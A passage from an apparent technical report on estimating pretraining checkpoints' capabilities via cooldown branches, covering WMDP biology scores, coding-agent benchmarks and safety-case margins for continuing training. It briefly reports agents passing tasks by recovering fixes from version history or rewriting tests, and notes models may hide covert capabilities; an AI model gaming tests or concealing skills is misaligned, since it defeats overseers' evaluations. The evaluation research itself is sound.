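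Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the raw score stayed near 61, going from 60.96 to 60.76, while the score after SFT rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the raw score rose only from 64.59 to 65.21, while the score after SFT rose from 70.54 to 72.93. A developer who watched only the raw scores might have concluded that the run had stopped improving.

The rank correlation between raw and tuned scores was 0.80 for the 13 checkpoints up to 7 trillion tokens and 0.44 for the 10 later ones. The team ranked the two groups separately because the earlier checkpoints went through the SFT data twice and the later ones once. With only 10 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.44 could arise by chance even if raw and tuned scores were unrelated. The later raw scores also spanned only 1.2 points, so small fluctuations could change their order.

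The published scores of the lightly fine-tuned models have a rank correlation of 0.96 with training step in both groups. For the raw models, the correlation is about 0.84 in the first group and 0.42 in the second. Scores therefore tracked training progress much more consistently after light fine-tuning. However, the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, and some of the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks, since the team used 13 for the tuned models and 22 for the raw ones.

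These results can't show whether cooled-down checkpoints make better or worse starting points, because none of the 23 checkpoints was cooled down. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-4}$ for all of them and fell only in the last 200 billion tokens of the run, when the team was training the model on very long texts.

They also don't show whether a cooled-down branch would have revealed the same improvement. It might have, if growing noise had hidden the progress during training. Constant noise would lower every raw score about equally and leave the upward trend visible. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows on a small scale that noise can hide gains in this way. In a 135-million-parameter model, weight decay kept the effective learning rate higher, which sped up learning but added noise. After a cooldown lasting 10% of the run, the model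 with weight decay still had a higher loss than one without it, but a longer cooldown revealed its advantage.

The other possibility is that the later 801 checkpoints were better at learning from the SFT data but were not yet better base models. Two cooldown branches with the same mix, ending at 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, could have distinguished these explanations. A clearly higher score at 7 trillion would have meant that the learning rate had masked the improvement, while equal scores would have meant that a cooldown branch also failed to detect it.

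### Reinforcement learning from a branch

The ideal experiment would run the same reinforcement learning (RL) on a cooled branch and on its uncooled parent. No published experiment seems to do this, but the available studies each cover part of the question.

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, at a constant learning rate, then cooled them down in three separate branches of 20 billion tokens each. One branch used short worked solutions, one used long reasoning traces and one used both. They then applied RL to all three. The constant-rate stage alone improved math scores by 10 to 20%. After RL, the models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size, which had responded to RL much better than the original Llama models. The three branches behaved differently during RL, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect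 of the cooldown, because all three had one and their data differed.

Preliminary experiments by Wang and colleagues show that two branches with nearly the same base score can have quite different potential for RL. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different math collections, lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve each time. The base scores differed only slightly. After RL, the models trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro had improved considerably, while those trained on FineMath-4plus had barely improved and repeated themselves until their answers reached the length limit. Adding long reasoning traces to mid-training also made little difference to the base score but a large one after RL. When mid-training was extended to as many as 100 billion tokens, the gains seen after RL often didn't appear in the base model's scores at all.

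RL can improve a checkpoint even when the learning rate has barely decayed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens, RL raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs with other random seeds failed. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, so at 4 billion tokens it was still at roughly 98% of its peak. Later checkpoints had both a lower learning rate and more training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

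In the same study, SFT caused some forgetting, lowering scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. If that also holds for cooled-down models, their extra fragility matters less when developers apply RL directly to the base model. But most developers do SFT first, so the damage comes before RL begins. The damage may also persist through RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model that was two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified after SFT was still ahead after 20 steps of RL, although that is a very short run with one random seed.

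RL is also less likely than SFT to supply a missing cooldown. Wang and colleagues used an RL learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 1/300 of the SFT rate that suited several of the uncooled models. At that rate, the weights in the noisy quadratic would take about 300 times as many steps to settle. A cooled branch might therefore have an advantage if RL follows pretraining directly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for this, because it found that pretraining loss predicts the level of performance after RL in models trained on chess, and a cooldown lowers the loss. But the relation may not hold across schedules, since in Yano and colleagues' experiments the models with lower loss did worse after SFT.

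Bansal and colleagues found that a model's chance of solving a problem within several attempts before RL predicted its performance after RL. Before any RL, developers can therefore give the branch and its parent many attempts at each problem, which takes little compute. If only the parent solves a problem, that is a reason to include the parent in the RL tests.

### Tuning the branch and its parent

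A cooldown branch usually scores lower than the post-trained model it stands in for, as with the base models that solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning the branch removes most of this error, but a smaller gap can remain because the uncooled parent may do better after the same fine-tuning. In the six settings Yano and colleagues tested, the remaining gap averaged about 1.5 points and was 20 points on one test.

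On tests of recall, the cooled-down branch can score higher than the fine-tuned model. Marin's finished eight-billion-parameter base model scored 67.6 on MMLU with five examples in the prompt and 65.9 with none, and SFT reduced the score to 61.6. SFT raised the model's GSM8K score from 61.3 to 68.9. A developer who wants to know what someone could get out of the model should use the higher score on each test, since whoever has the weights can use either version.

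The safest procedure is to fine-tune both the cooled branch and the main-run checkpoint taken at the token count where the branch ends. Both need the same data but separate sweeps of the SFT learning rate, because a rate that works well for one may work poorly for the other. The developer should choose each rate using practice questions similar to those in the capability test. Choosing it by a general measure such as AlpacaEval could hide the skill being tested, and choosing it on the test questions would inflate the score.

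The amount of fine-tuning can change which copy comes out ahead. To compare base models, *No Second Run* fits the score after $N$ steps of SFT with

$$s(N)=b+k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $b$ is the score at the first measured point, $N_0$, and $k$ is the gain from ten times as much data. Its team has used this only to compare different models, but it would also suit a branch and its parent. Suppose the branch starts at 60 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, and the parent starts at 57 and gains 6. The branch leads until both have had about 32 times the initial amount of data. After 100 times as much, the parent leads by 69 to 68. A single light fine-tuning run would have picked the wrong copy.

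Trying six learning rates for each copy would take 76 billion tokens in total, assuming 6.33 billion per run as for the 801 model. That is a little over a third of the tokens in one LLM-jp-4 cooldown. The developer can also fine-tune the checkpoint from which the branch started before the cooldown finishes. If that copy already comes close to a limit, the developer has an early warning.

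## Whether branches overstate or understate hazardous and agentic skills

No developer seems to have published biological, chemical or cyber scores for a cooldown branch, or compared a branch with its constant-rate control on long agent tasks. The closest evidence comes from models whose developers either changed the training data while lowering the learning rate or tested the models only after fine-tuning. Conclusions about branches are therefore inferences, some much more reliable than others.

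A branch estimates the finish-now score, but the standard for a safety test should be how well a capable team could make the checkpoint perform with post-training, good prompts and tools. A branch understates a skill if it scores below that level and overstates it if it scores above.

Hazardous knowledge means facts that could help someone cause serious harm, and developers test it largely with questions. Agentic skill means the ability to complete long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and developers test it by checking whether the model completed the task. A branch can overstate one of these and understate the other.

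### Knowledge of dangerous biology

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes it as nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a low score doesn't prove a hazardous capability is gone, and that training data resembling the questions can inflate a score.

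The most relevant experiment on such knowledge varied the training data in two stages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens. Half of the final stage was new web text, and most of the rest was research papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. They chose this mix partly to raise the WMDP biology score, to get a strong baseline for measuring the effect of removing dangerous text.

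The final stage resembles a cooldown on selected data. But as with Covenant-72B, the learning rate had already fallen along a cosine curve (here to 4% of its peak) and risen again before the final drop, so the models had probably already gained much of the benefit of a lower rate.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous biology in two ways. A strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the last. A looser filter passed those documents to a classifier and removed only the ones the classifier flagged. The biology scores below leave out questions that are easy to guess or unsuitable for the format. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

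| Filter in the first stage | Filter in the final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

Filtering both stages lowered the multiple-choice score by 6 to 9 points and the hidden-options score by 10 to 12, with little change in general knowledge. Changing only the final-stage filter made hardly any difference. The looser filter lowered the multiple-choice score by about 1.5 points and raised the hidden-options score by 0.6 to 2.3, differences that could easily be due to chance because each score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.7 points.

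The final-stage text could still matter, because both filters removed a lot of dangerous text and none of the five models had only one stage filtered. Researchers would need a model with a filtered first stage and an unfiltered final stage to find out how much a model can learn during a cooldown. The team has released checkpoints from before the final stage, so other researchers could also measure how much that stage changed the scores.

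O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the missing material to the finished, filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related papers for up to 10,000 steps, but the models largely failed to learn it. This suggests that a small amount of late training can't easily replace knowledge that pretraining left out. A cooldown might still teach it, because cooldowns usually last tens of billions of tokens.

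### Answering questions without knowing the subject

A model can often pick the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question from the wording of the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology test. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the options, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right.

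The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on those 405 questions and 43.2% on the remaining 868. It scored 52.8% on the whole test, so the easily guessed questions raised its overall score by almost 10 points.

To make guessing harder, O'Brien and colleagues also hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, after correcting for length. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, but 34% to 37% on the multiple-choice one. Much of the difference probably comes from ruling out implausible options. Some of it could come from partial knowledge, which is enough to pick the right answer when the options are shown but not enough to make it the most probable one when they are hidden.

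Practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a model's biology score without teaching it any biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two finished models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing text that contained terms from their list. The biology score rose by 2.1 points in the unfiltered model and 2.0 in the filtered one. These gains are small and could be partly chance, but their similar size is consistent with both models getting better at the format. Both had already seen 8.4 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, in their final training stage, so a checkpoint trained only on web text might gain more from such practice.

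This can easily be mistaken for new knowledge. Suppose a checkpoint can answer 20% of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. It scores $20+80/4=40\%$. During a cooldown on instruction data, it learns to rule out one wrong option on each of the remaining questions. It now scores $20+80/3\approx47\%$. A developer who assumed that the model still guessed among all four options would conclude that it could answer 29% of the questions without guessing, when the true figure was still 20%.

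This can happen with ordinary training recipes. *Nemotron 3 Super* says the last 5 trillion of the model's 25 trillion pretraining tokens focused on high-quality data and benchmark accuracy, and the synthetic pretraining data that Nvidia released with the model includes multiple-choice questions. A branch cooled down on a similar mix would probably do better on WMDP even if the mix contained no dangerous biology.

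Developers can check whether a branch is only guessing better by giving it and the raw checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions in three forms: complete, with the options hidden, and with only the options. Better guessing would be the likely explanation if the branch scored higher than the checkpoint on the complete questions and on the options alone, but not with the options hidden.

A closed-book test can also make a model look less useful than it is. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on biology questions. A branch that lacks a fact may therefore still use it once a search tool finds it. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, so the model may contribute little. It would contribute more if the task required combining many passages, which their test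 did not measure.

### How errors add up over a long task

Errors compound over an agent's task as they do over the 100-step problems described earlier. If the agent gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. Over 20 steps, 95% reliability per step gives a 36% chance of success, and 98% gives 67%.

But the formula assumes that every error is fatal, and real agents can often notice an error and try again. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps, the chance of success becomes

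$$\big(p+(1-p)\,r\big)^n.$$

If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, repairing a third of its errors raises its chance of completing the task from 36% to 51%, and repairing two thirds raises it to 71%.

Base models are bad at repairing their mistakes. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of two models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. After a failed test, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made a valid new edit 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. For MiMo-V2.5, the rates were 28% and 57%. These rates don't directly measure $r$, because a valid edit isn't always correct, and the two versions also ran in different setups. Still, a branch without post-training probably fails many tasks because of errors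 that a post-trained agent would have recovered from.

### A coding agent across a cooldown

Base models often score zero on agent tasks, and *Before They Can Solve* attributes most of the problem to tool calls, which many base models can't reliably write in the required format. Qin and colleagues avoided this by presenting the task as a document for the model to continue. The document starts with three steps from a post-trained model's session and marks each command with simple tags. If the model repeats itself or submits an answer without editing any code, it gets one hint.

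With this setup, all six published base models that Qin and colleagues tested solved some tasks, with success rates from 7% to 38% on a single attempt. On the same 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 33% with the tagged document but only 4% when the whole session had to be in JSON, a strict data format. The three opening steps also help, since the model scored 24% without them. The researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution, but the steps can point the model towards relevant files, so the scores are slightly too high.

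Qin and colleagues then tested nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In the second stage of training, they lowered the learning rate while training on higher-quality text, which included questions and instructions but no agent sessions. The table shows how much scores changed over the last third of each of the first four stages.

| Stage | Change on SWE-bench Verified | Change on ordinary benchmarks |
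|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| Falling learning rate, better text | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| Agent sessions added, 32K context | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| More agent sessions, 128K context | +1.10 | −0.13 |

The falling learning rate and better text helped ordinary benchmarks most and the coding agent least. This is the closest published measurement to an agent test on a cooldown branch, and it suggests that the usual jump in scores may not extend to agent tasks. But it covers only the end of the stage, so it would have missed an early rise like the one in LLM-jp-4, where scores rose soon after the rate began to fall. The gain of 0.73 points could also be chance, since randomness between attempts alone gives a standard error of up to 0.67.

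The share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97% over the whole second stage. If a task took 20 calls and a single invalid one ended the attempt, about 1% of attempts would have completed all 20 before the stage and 55% after it. But the model solved only 10% of the tasks at the end of the stage. By then, invalid tool calls were no longer the main obstacle, because only 36% of attempts produced a code change that could be applied.

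After the third stage, 64% of attempts produced such a change and the model solved 27% of the tasks. This stage added agent sessions and longer texts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The second-stage model had trained on texts of only 8,000 tokens, and Qin and colleagues had to extend its context window to test it, which may have lowered its score. A developer who had tested only the cooled-down model would have measured little more than a third of the score it reached one stage later.

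One result suggests a larger benefit from the cooldown itself. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can train other agents. In a run by Opus 5.5, the final learning-rate decay raised the score on its development evaluation by 6.8 points. This is weak evidence about long tasks in general because it comes from a single run and a test used during development.

### Short tests that stand in for agent tasks

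Full agent tasks are hard to run on base models, so developers often rely on shorter tests, some of which barely predict agentic skill. *Before They Can Solve* compared ten base models' scores on shorter tests with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. For HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the rank correlation was −0.39, which is compatible with no relation given only ten models. For RepoBench, which tests code completion using other files in the same project, it was 0.83. A branch that gains ten points on HumanEval may therefore be no closer to being a capable coding agent.

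*Before They Can Solve* proposes testing base models in the middle of a task. It replays a stronger model's successful session and runs the project's tests after every code change to find the first step after which they pass. The base model receives everything before that step and has to continue. With 16 attempts per task, the rank correlation between base models' scores and their later performance was 0.95 when the sessions came from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE, and 0.99 when they came from SWE-bench Verified.

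This kind of test can detect that a branch can take the crucial step even if it can't yet run a whole session. The stronger model did all the earlier work, so the test can't show that the branch would have reached that point alone, and a high score could overstate how well it would do unaided.

The method may also be too coarse to distinguish between branches in a series. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, from another Nvidia team with some of the same members, measured the probability that base models gave to decisive steps. The measurements improved with extra training but did not track post-training results closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe. The ten models in the other study came from different families and differed widely in skill. Neighbouring branches of one run are much more alike, so telling them apart is probably more like choosing between recipes.

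### Agent data before post-training

Developers increasingly add agent sessions to the training data before post-training, and a cooldown on ordinary text doesn't show their effect. *No Second Run* describes how the 801-30B-A3B team turned 220,000 code changes from real software projects into tasks with automatic tests. Agents attempted the tasks in nine harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The team kept 1.1 million sessions, averaging 91,000 tokens each. Together with other sources, these sessions provided 134 billion tokens of agent data.

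The team added the data in the last stage of pretraining, when the context grew to about 262,000 tokens and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value. Agent sessions made up 15% of this stage's roughly 200 billion tokens, so the model probably saw about 30 billion of the 134 billion tokens. The team then applied its light SFT, with no reinforcement learning, and compared the result with fully post-trained models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

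| Test | 801-30B-A3B after light SFT | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.95 | 71.65 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | 48.29 | 45.28 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software vulnerabilities) | 38.90 | 24.22 |
| KernelBench (writing efficient code for AI chips) | 77.60 | 37.20 |

The SFT data was nearly all mathematics, science and code exercises, so most of the agentic skill probably came from pretraining. The CyberGym result is the closest thing to a published cyber score for a cooled-down model. But we don't know how much the cooldown itself contributed, because the team reports no agent scores from before the last stage, and that stage combined the agent data, the longer context and the lower learning rate.

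At 11.5 trillion tokens, just before its context length increased, the model had trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, and the average agent session was more than 20 times as long. A cooldown branch from that checkpoint with the same data mix would have measured the main run's progress correctly, but it probably would have missed most of the agentic skill that another 300 billion tokens of training brought out.

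Nvidia ran a more controlled comparison in *Priming Base Models*. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens of software data, once with agent sessions and once without, then applied the same 100-billion-token SFT to both models and the original. On SWE-bench Verified, the original scored 59.7, the model without agent sessions 60.5 and the model with them 63.5. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the scores in the same order were 22.9, 18.5 and 25.1. Nvidia ran each comparison once and warns that differences of one or two points may be noise.

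Longer training on the full mix brought further gains. After 500 billion tokens and the same SFT, the model failed by filling its context in 0.6% of SWE-bench Pro attempts, down from 4.1%. After 280 billion tokens, a larger Nemotron model improved from 11.7 to 15.7 on DeepSWE, which has especially long tasks.

Nvidia held the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so agent data can help without a cooldown. Nvidia's gains were much smaller than the jump from 10% to 27% that Qin and colleagues saw before any SFT. Large amounts of SFT probably teach many of the same habits as agent data, so leaving out agent data should distort a branch's score most when the developer tests the base model directly.

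*Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a smaller model. Over 340 billion tokens of agentic mid-training, the model's score on APTBench rose by more than 6%, with each doubling of the data adding roughly the same amount. After post-training, it also scored higher on most agent benchmarks than a version without this stage. The post-training results are stronger evidence than the APTBench gain, because APTBench turns agent sessions into questions, and *Before They Can Solve* judged 43% of the 1,682 software questions it checked to be invalid. Often the official answer was wrong or another answer was also right.

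### What pushes a score down or up

| Cause | Knowledge questions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No post-training | Little effect, and sometimes a higher score | Much too low |
| No tools | Too low if a search could supply the facts | Much too low |
| Short context | Little effect | Too low |
| No agent data in the cooldown | Little effect | Too low |
| Cooldown too short | Slightly too low | Too low, perhaps more so on long tasks |
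| Cooldown data that resembles the test | Too high | Too high if the sessions resemble the test |
| Scarce good data spent in one branch | Too high as a forecast | Too high as a forecast |
| Best of several branches reported | Slightly too high | Slightly too high |

A forecast of the final model based on a short branch's score may be too high if the branch uses scarce data in a higher concentration than the final cooldown can. Suppose a developer has 40 billion tokens of excellent technical text. That text can make up 40% of a 100-billion-token branch, but it makes up less than 1% of a 5-trillion-token final cooldown unless the developer repeats it many times. If the developer continues the main run from the cooled-down branch, the model will also have already trained on the text before the final cooldown.

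Reporting the best score from several branches overstates capability by an amount that is easy to estimate. If the branches are equally capable and their scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of four will be about $1.0\,\sigma$ too high on average, and the best of eight about $1.4\,\sigma$, or about 2 points if $\sigma$ is 1.5 points. Retesting the best branch on new questions removes the part of this error that comes from the choice of questions. A second cooldown with the same recipe would also show whether that branch had a lucky order of training text.

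The 801 team makes a related choice when it evaluates base checkpoints, taking the highest score across several ways of prompting. This is sensible for a capability test because the right prompt can reveal a skill that others miss, but on a small test the highest score also partly reflects luck.

Agents can also pass a task without solving it. The 801 team found sessions in which agents could recover the original fix from a project's version history, install a corrected copy of the software or rewrite the tests. The team added safeguards against these shortcuts for SWE-bench Verified. Base models seem to try such shortcuts less often. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 sessions for network access and found only 17 that appeared to be looking for a reference solution, which could have raised any model's score by at most 0.23 points. They did not look for shortcuts that needed no network, so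 the true number of attempts may be higher.

### The likely net error for knowledge

A same-mix branch probably measures hazardous knowledge fairly accurately if the questions are hard to guess. Post-training adds few facts, and general knowledge scores fell in several of the SFT results described earlier. The remaining error is probably a slight understatement, caused by a short cooldown or by testing without a search tool.

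On standard multiple-choice questions, a branch cooled down on selected data is more likely to overstate knowledge than understate it. The easily guessed questions added almost 10 points to the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model's WMDP score, and instruction data can make a model better at guessing the answers. The difference between a raw checkpoint's score and such a branch's score is an even less reliable measure of new knowledge, because the cooldown may have trained the branch on a question format that the checkpoint had not seen.

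The error may be smaller in frontier models. Meta's largest Llama 3 model gained almost nothing from practice on benchmark training sets, so a very capable checkpoint may already handle the test format. A checkpoint may also have seen little text on the hazardous subject because the developer's filters removed it. The branch's low score would then be accurate for the model as it stands, but could understate what someone with the weights and the missing text could achieve. The 305-million-token fine-tuning experiment suggests that a small effort would not be enough, at least for a model of the size tested.

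Knowledge is also only one part of the ability to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP doesn't measure biological risk directly, which may depend on other abilities such as using tools or interpreting images. A branch could measure a model's knowledge correctly and still overstate or understate the danger.

### The likely net error for agentic skill

A plain cooldown branch very probably understates a model's potential agentic skill, and the error can be large. MiMo-V2.5 scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified as a base model, even with a setup designed for base models, and 74% after post-training. Choosing the best of eight branches would add only a point or two.

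One objection is that post-training and agent data teach new skills, so the branch correctly showed that the model lacked them. This is true of the finish-now score, but a safety test also has to consider how much training someone would need to add the skill. In *Before They Can Solve*, 16.8 billion tokens of SFT, less than a tenth of the tokens in one LLM-jp-4 cooldown, brought three base models to 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

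The understatement varies widely between models. When Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light SFT on 70,000 examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 7.4% to 19.6%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved only from 34.2% to 37.5%. Developers therefore can't correct a branch's agent score by adding a fixed number of points. The stronger model may have gained less because it had already seen similar data in pretraining.

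Giving a model several attempts at each task reveals part of the missing skill without any training. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 7.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 24.2% within eight attempts, but solved no task on all eight. As with pass@16, the relevant figure depends on whether an attacker can check each result and try again.

A branch could instead overstate the model's skill if the developer cools it down on agent sessions that closely resemble the test. Even without a leak, the harness affects the score. After full SFT, the original Nemotron model scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Verified in one harness and between 42.1 and 52.0 in five others. The highest score overstates how well the model would do in an unfamiliar setup, but it is the right one for estimating the most an attacker could get from the model, since the attacker can choose the harness.

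Nearly all of this evidence comes from software tasks. Cyberattacks are fairly similar, since they also involve reading code, running commands and recovering from failures, so branches likely understate skill at them too. Planning and troubleshooting laboratory work is less similar, because it depends on practical knowledge and on experiments that a computer can't check automatically. Branches probably also understate skill at agentic tasks in biology and chemistry, because they lack the same post-training and tools, but no published measurement shows by how much.

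## Using branch scores to decide whether a run may continue

A developer who wants to keep training because a branch scored low needs an argument that connects the score to the danger. In other industries, such an argument is called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea mainly to releasing a system to users, but notes that it can also inform decisions about using one inside the company. For a training run that is still under way, the argument would look like this:

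1. The branch's score is close to the checkpoint's finish-now score.
2. A known margin covers what post-training and elicitation would add.
3. No relevant skill jumps between this branch and the next.
4. The score plus the margin lies below the danger threshold.

So training may continue to the next branch.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, because it relies on the model lacking a dangerous skill. If the argument fails, the developer may still be able to argue that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model is unlikely to try to cause it.

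### A margin with invented numbers

The main run keeps improving while the developer waits for the next result, so the margin has to cover that growth too. A simple version of the condition is

$$\hat S+e+m+g\log_2\frac{n'}{n}<\Theta.$$

Here $\hat S$ is the branch's score, $e$ is an allowance for error, $m$ is the margin for post-training and elicitation, and $\Theta$ is the danger threshold. The branch ended at $n$ tokens, the main run will have reached $n'$ tokens when the next result arrives, and $g$ is the number of points the score gains each time the token count doubles.

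The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets a threshold of 60% on 400 unpublished hacking tasks. A branch that ends at 8 trillion tokens solves 22% of them. The limited number of tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and the order of the cooldown text adds variation of about 1 point, for a combined error of 2.3 points. A one-sided 95% allowance is therefore 3.8 points. The developer adds 2 more points because the cooldown may have been too short, which makes $e$ about 6.

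With 20 points for post-training and elicitation, the total is 48, leaving 12 points for growth. If the score rises by 8 points per doubling, the main run will use up those 12 points after one and a half doublings, at 22.6 trillion tokens.

The next branch has to end well before that, because testing takes time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluations lasting from less than a week to more than 20 business days. If testing takes four weeks and the main run processes 100 billion tokens a day, the run will be 2.8 trillion tokens further along when the result arrives.

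| Next branch ends at | Result arrives at | Growth since 8 trillion | Score plus all margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion | 7.1 points | 55.1% |
| 16 trillion | 18.8 trillion | 9.9 points | 57.9% |
| 20 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 12.1 points | 60.1% |
| 24 trillion | 26.8 trillion | 14.0 points | 62.0% |

The next branch must end by 19.8 trillion tokens. Spacing branches more closely leaves more room for mistakes in the other numbers but requires more cooldowns.

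The result depends heavily on the elicitation margin. If $m$ were 28 points instead of 20, only 4 points would remain, and the main run would use them up by 11.3 trillion tokens. The first branch's result arrives when the main run has reached 10.8 trillion, so the developer would have five days to pause or strengthen its safeguards, which is far too little time to test another branch. Using 1,600 tasks instead of 400 would reduce the error allowance by only 1.4 points, so the developer would gain more from finding out how much post-training adds.

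### How close the branch is to the finish-now score

The dangerous error in this decision is a branch score that is too low, because it could let a dangerous run continue, whereas a score that is too high may only stop a run needlessly. The developer therefore has to limit how far the branch might underestimate the model's capability.

A developer can estimate how far a short cooldown's score falls below the finish-now score by running a longer cooldown that ends at a token count the run has already passed. This still only checks one cooldown against another, because the finish-now score can only be measured through cooldowns. The allowance for the shortfall should grow during the run, since the loss that a cooldown removes can grow too. Fine-tuning is a separate source of error. After Yano and colleagues fine-tuned a cooled model and its uncooled counterpart, the cooled model scored 20 points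 lower on one arithmetic test, which is more than the 12 points left for growth in the example. Testing both the cooled and uncooled copies after fine-tuning guards against this error.

A cooldown wouldn't help reveal a skill that the model was deliberately hiding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

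### Whether the elicitation margin is known

Applying one model's margin to another is the hardest part of the argument to defend for agentic skills. The same light fine-tuning added 12 points to one of Qin and colleagues' base models and only 3 to another, so a margin measured on one model can be far too small for another.

Instead of borrowing a margin, the developer can post-train the branch and test the result. Then $\hat S$ already includes most of the improvement, and $m$ has to cover only what a more determined team could add. This takes more compute and time, but it replaces the least certain number in the calculation with a measurement.

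The testers' access to the model also affects how large $m$ has to be. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its internal activity are less likely to miss dangerous capabilities than evaluators who can only send it prompts. An outside team that can only prompt a cooldown branch would mostly measure the weaknesses of a base model, so the developer should add a larger margin to the team's result.

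Even a well-measured margin goes out of date as tools and fine-tuning methods improve. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that developers must assume others can get more from a model than the developers' own tests demonstrate, and should set thresholds accordingly. Someone who steals a checkpoint can keep it and use these improvements later. Stelling and colleagues found that Microsoft had committed to retesting models at least every six months to account for such progress, but seven of the twelve companies they reviewed scored 10% or less on describing how post-training improvements affect their assessments.

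### Jumps between two branches

The growth term assumes that the score rises by about the same amount each time the token count doubles. Anthropic's report lists another limitation, that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale." OpenAI similarly says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, partly because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

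*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It infers that a model's risk could change over a threefold increase or less. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to tokens, so a threefold increase would take the run in the example from 8 to 24 trillion tokens. A dangerous skill could therefore develop almost completely by the time the run reaches the 22.6 trillion tokens that smooth growth seems to allow.

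Testing at closer intervals helps with skills that emerge over a range like this. If a skill develops evenly on a logarithmic scale over a fivefold increase in training tokens, at most 43% of the rise can happen between consecutive tests when they are run at every doubling, compared with 86% when they are run at every fourfold increase. But even closely spaced branches can miss a skill that appears within a few hundred billion tokens.

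Some jumps are predictable because the developer causes them by changing the training. When Qin and colleagues added agent sessions and longer texts, the share of tasks their model solved rose from 10% to 27% in one stage. That 17-point increase would use up the whole growth allowance in the example. Growth measured on the old data is of little use for predicting the effect of such a change, so the developer should cool down a branch on the new data, or test a small run on agent data, before switching the main run.

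### Putting a number on danger

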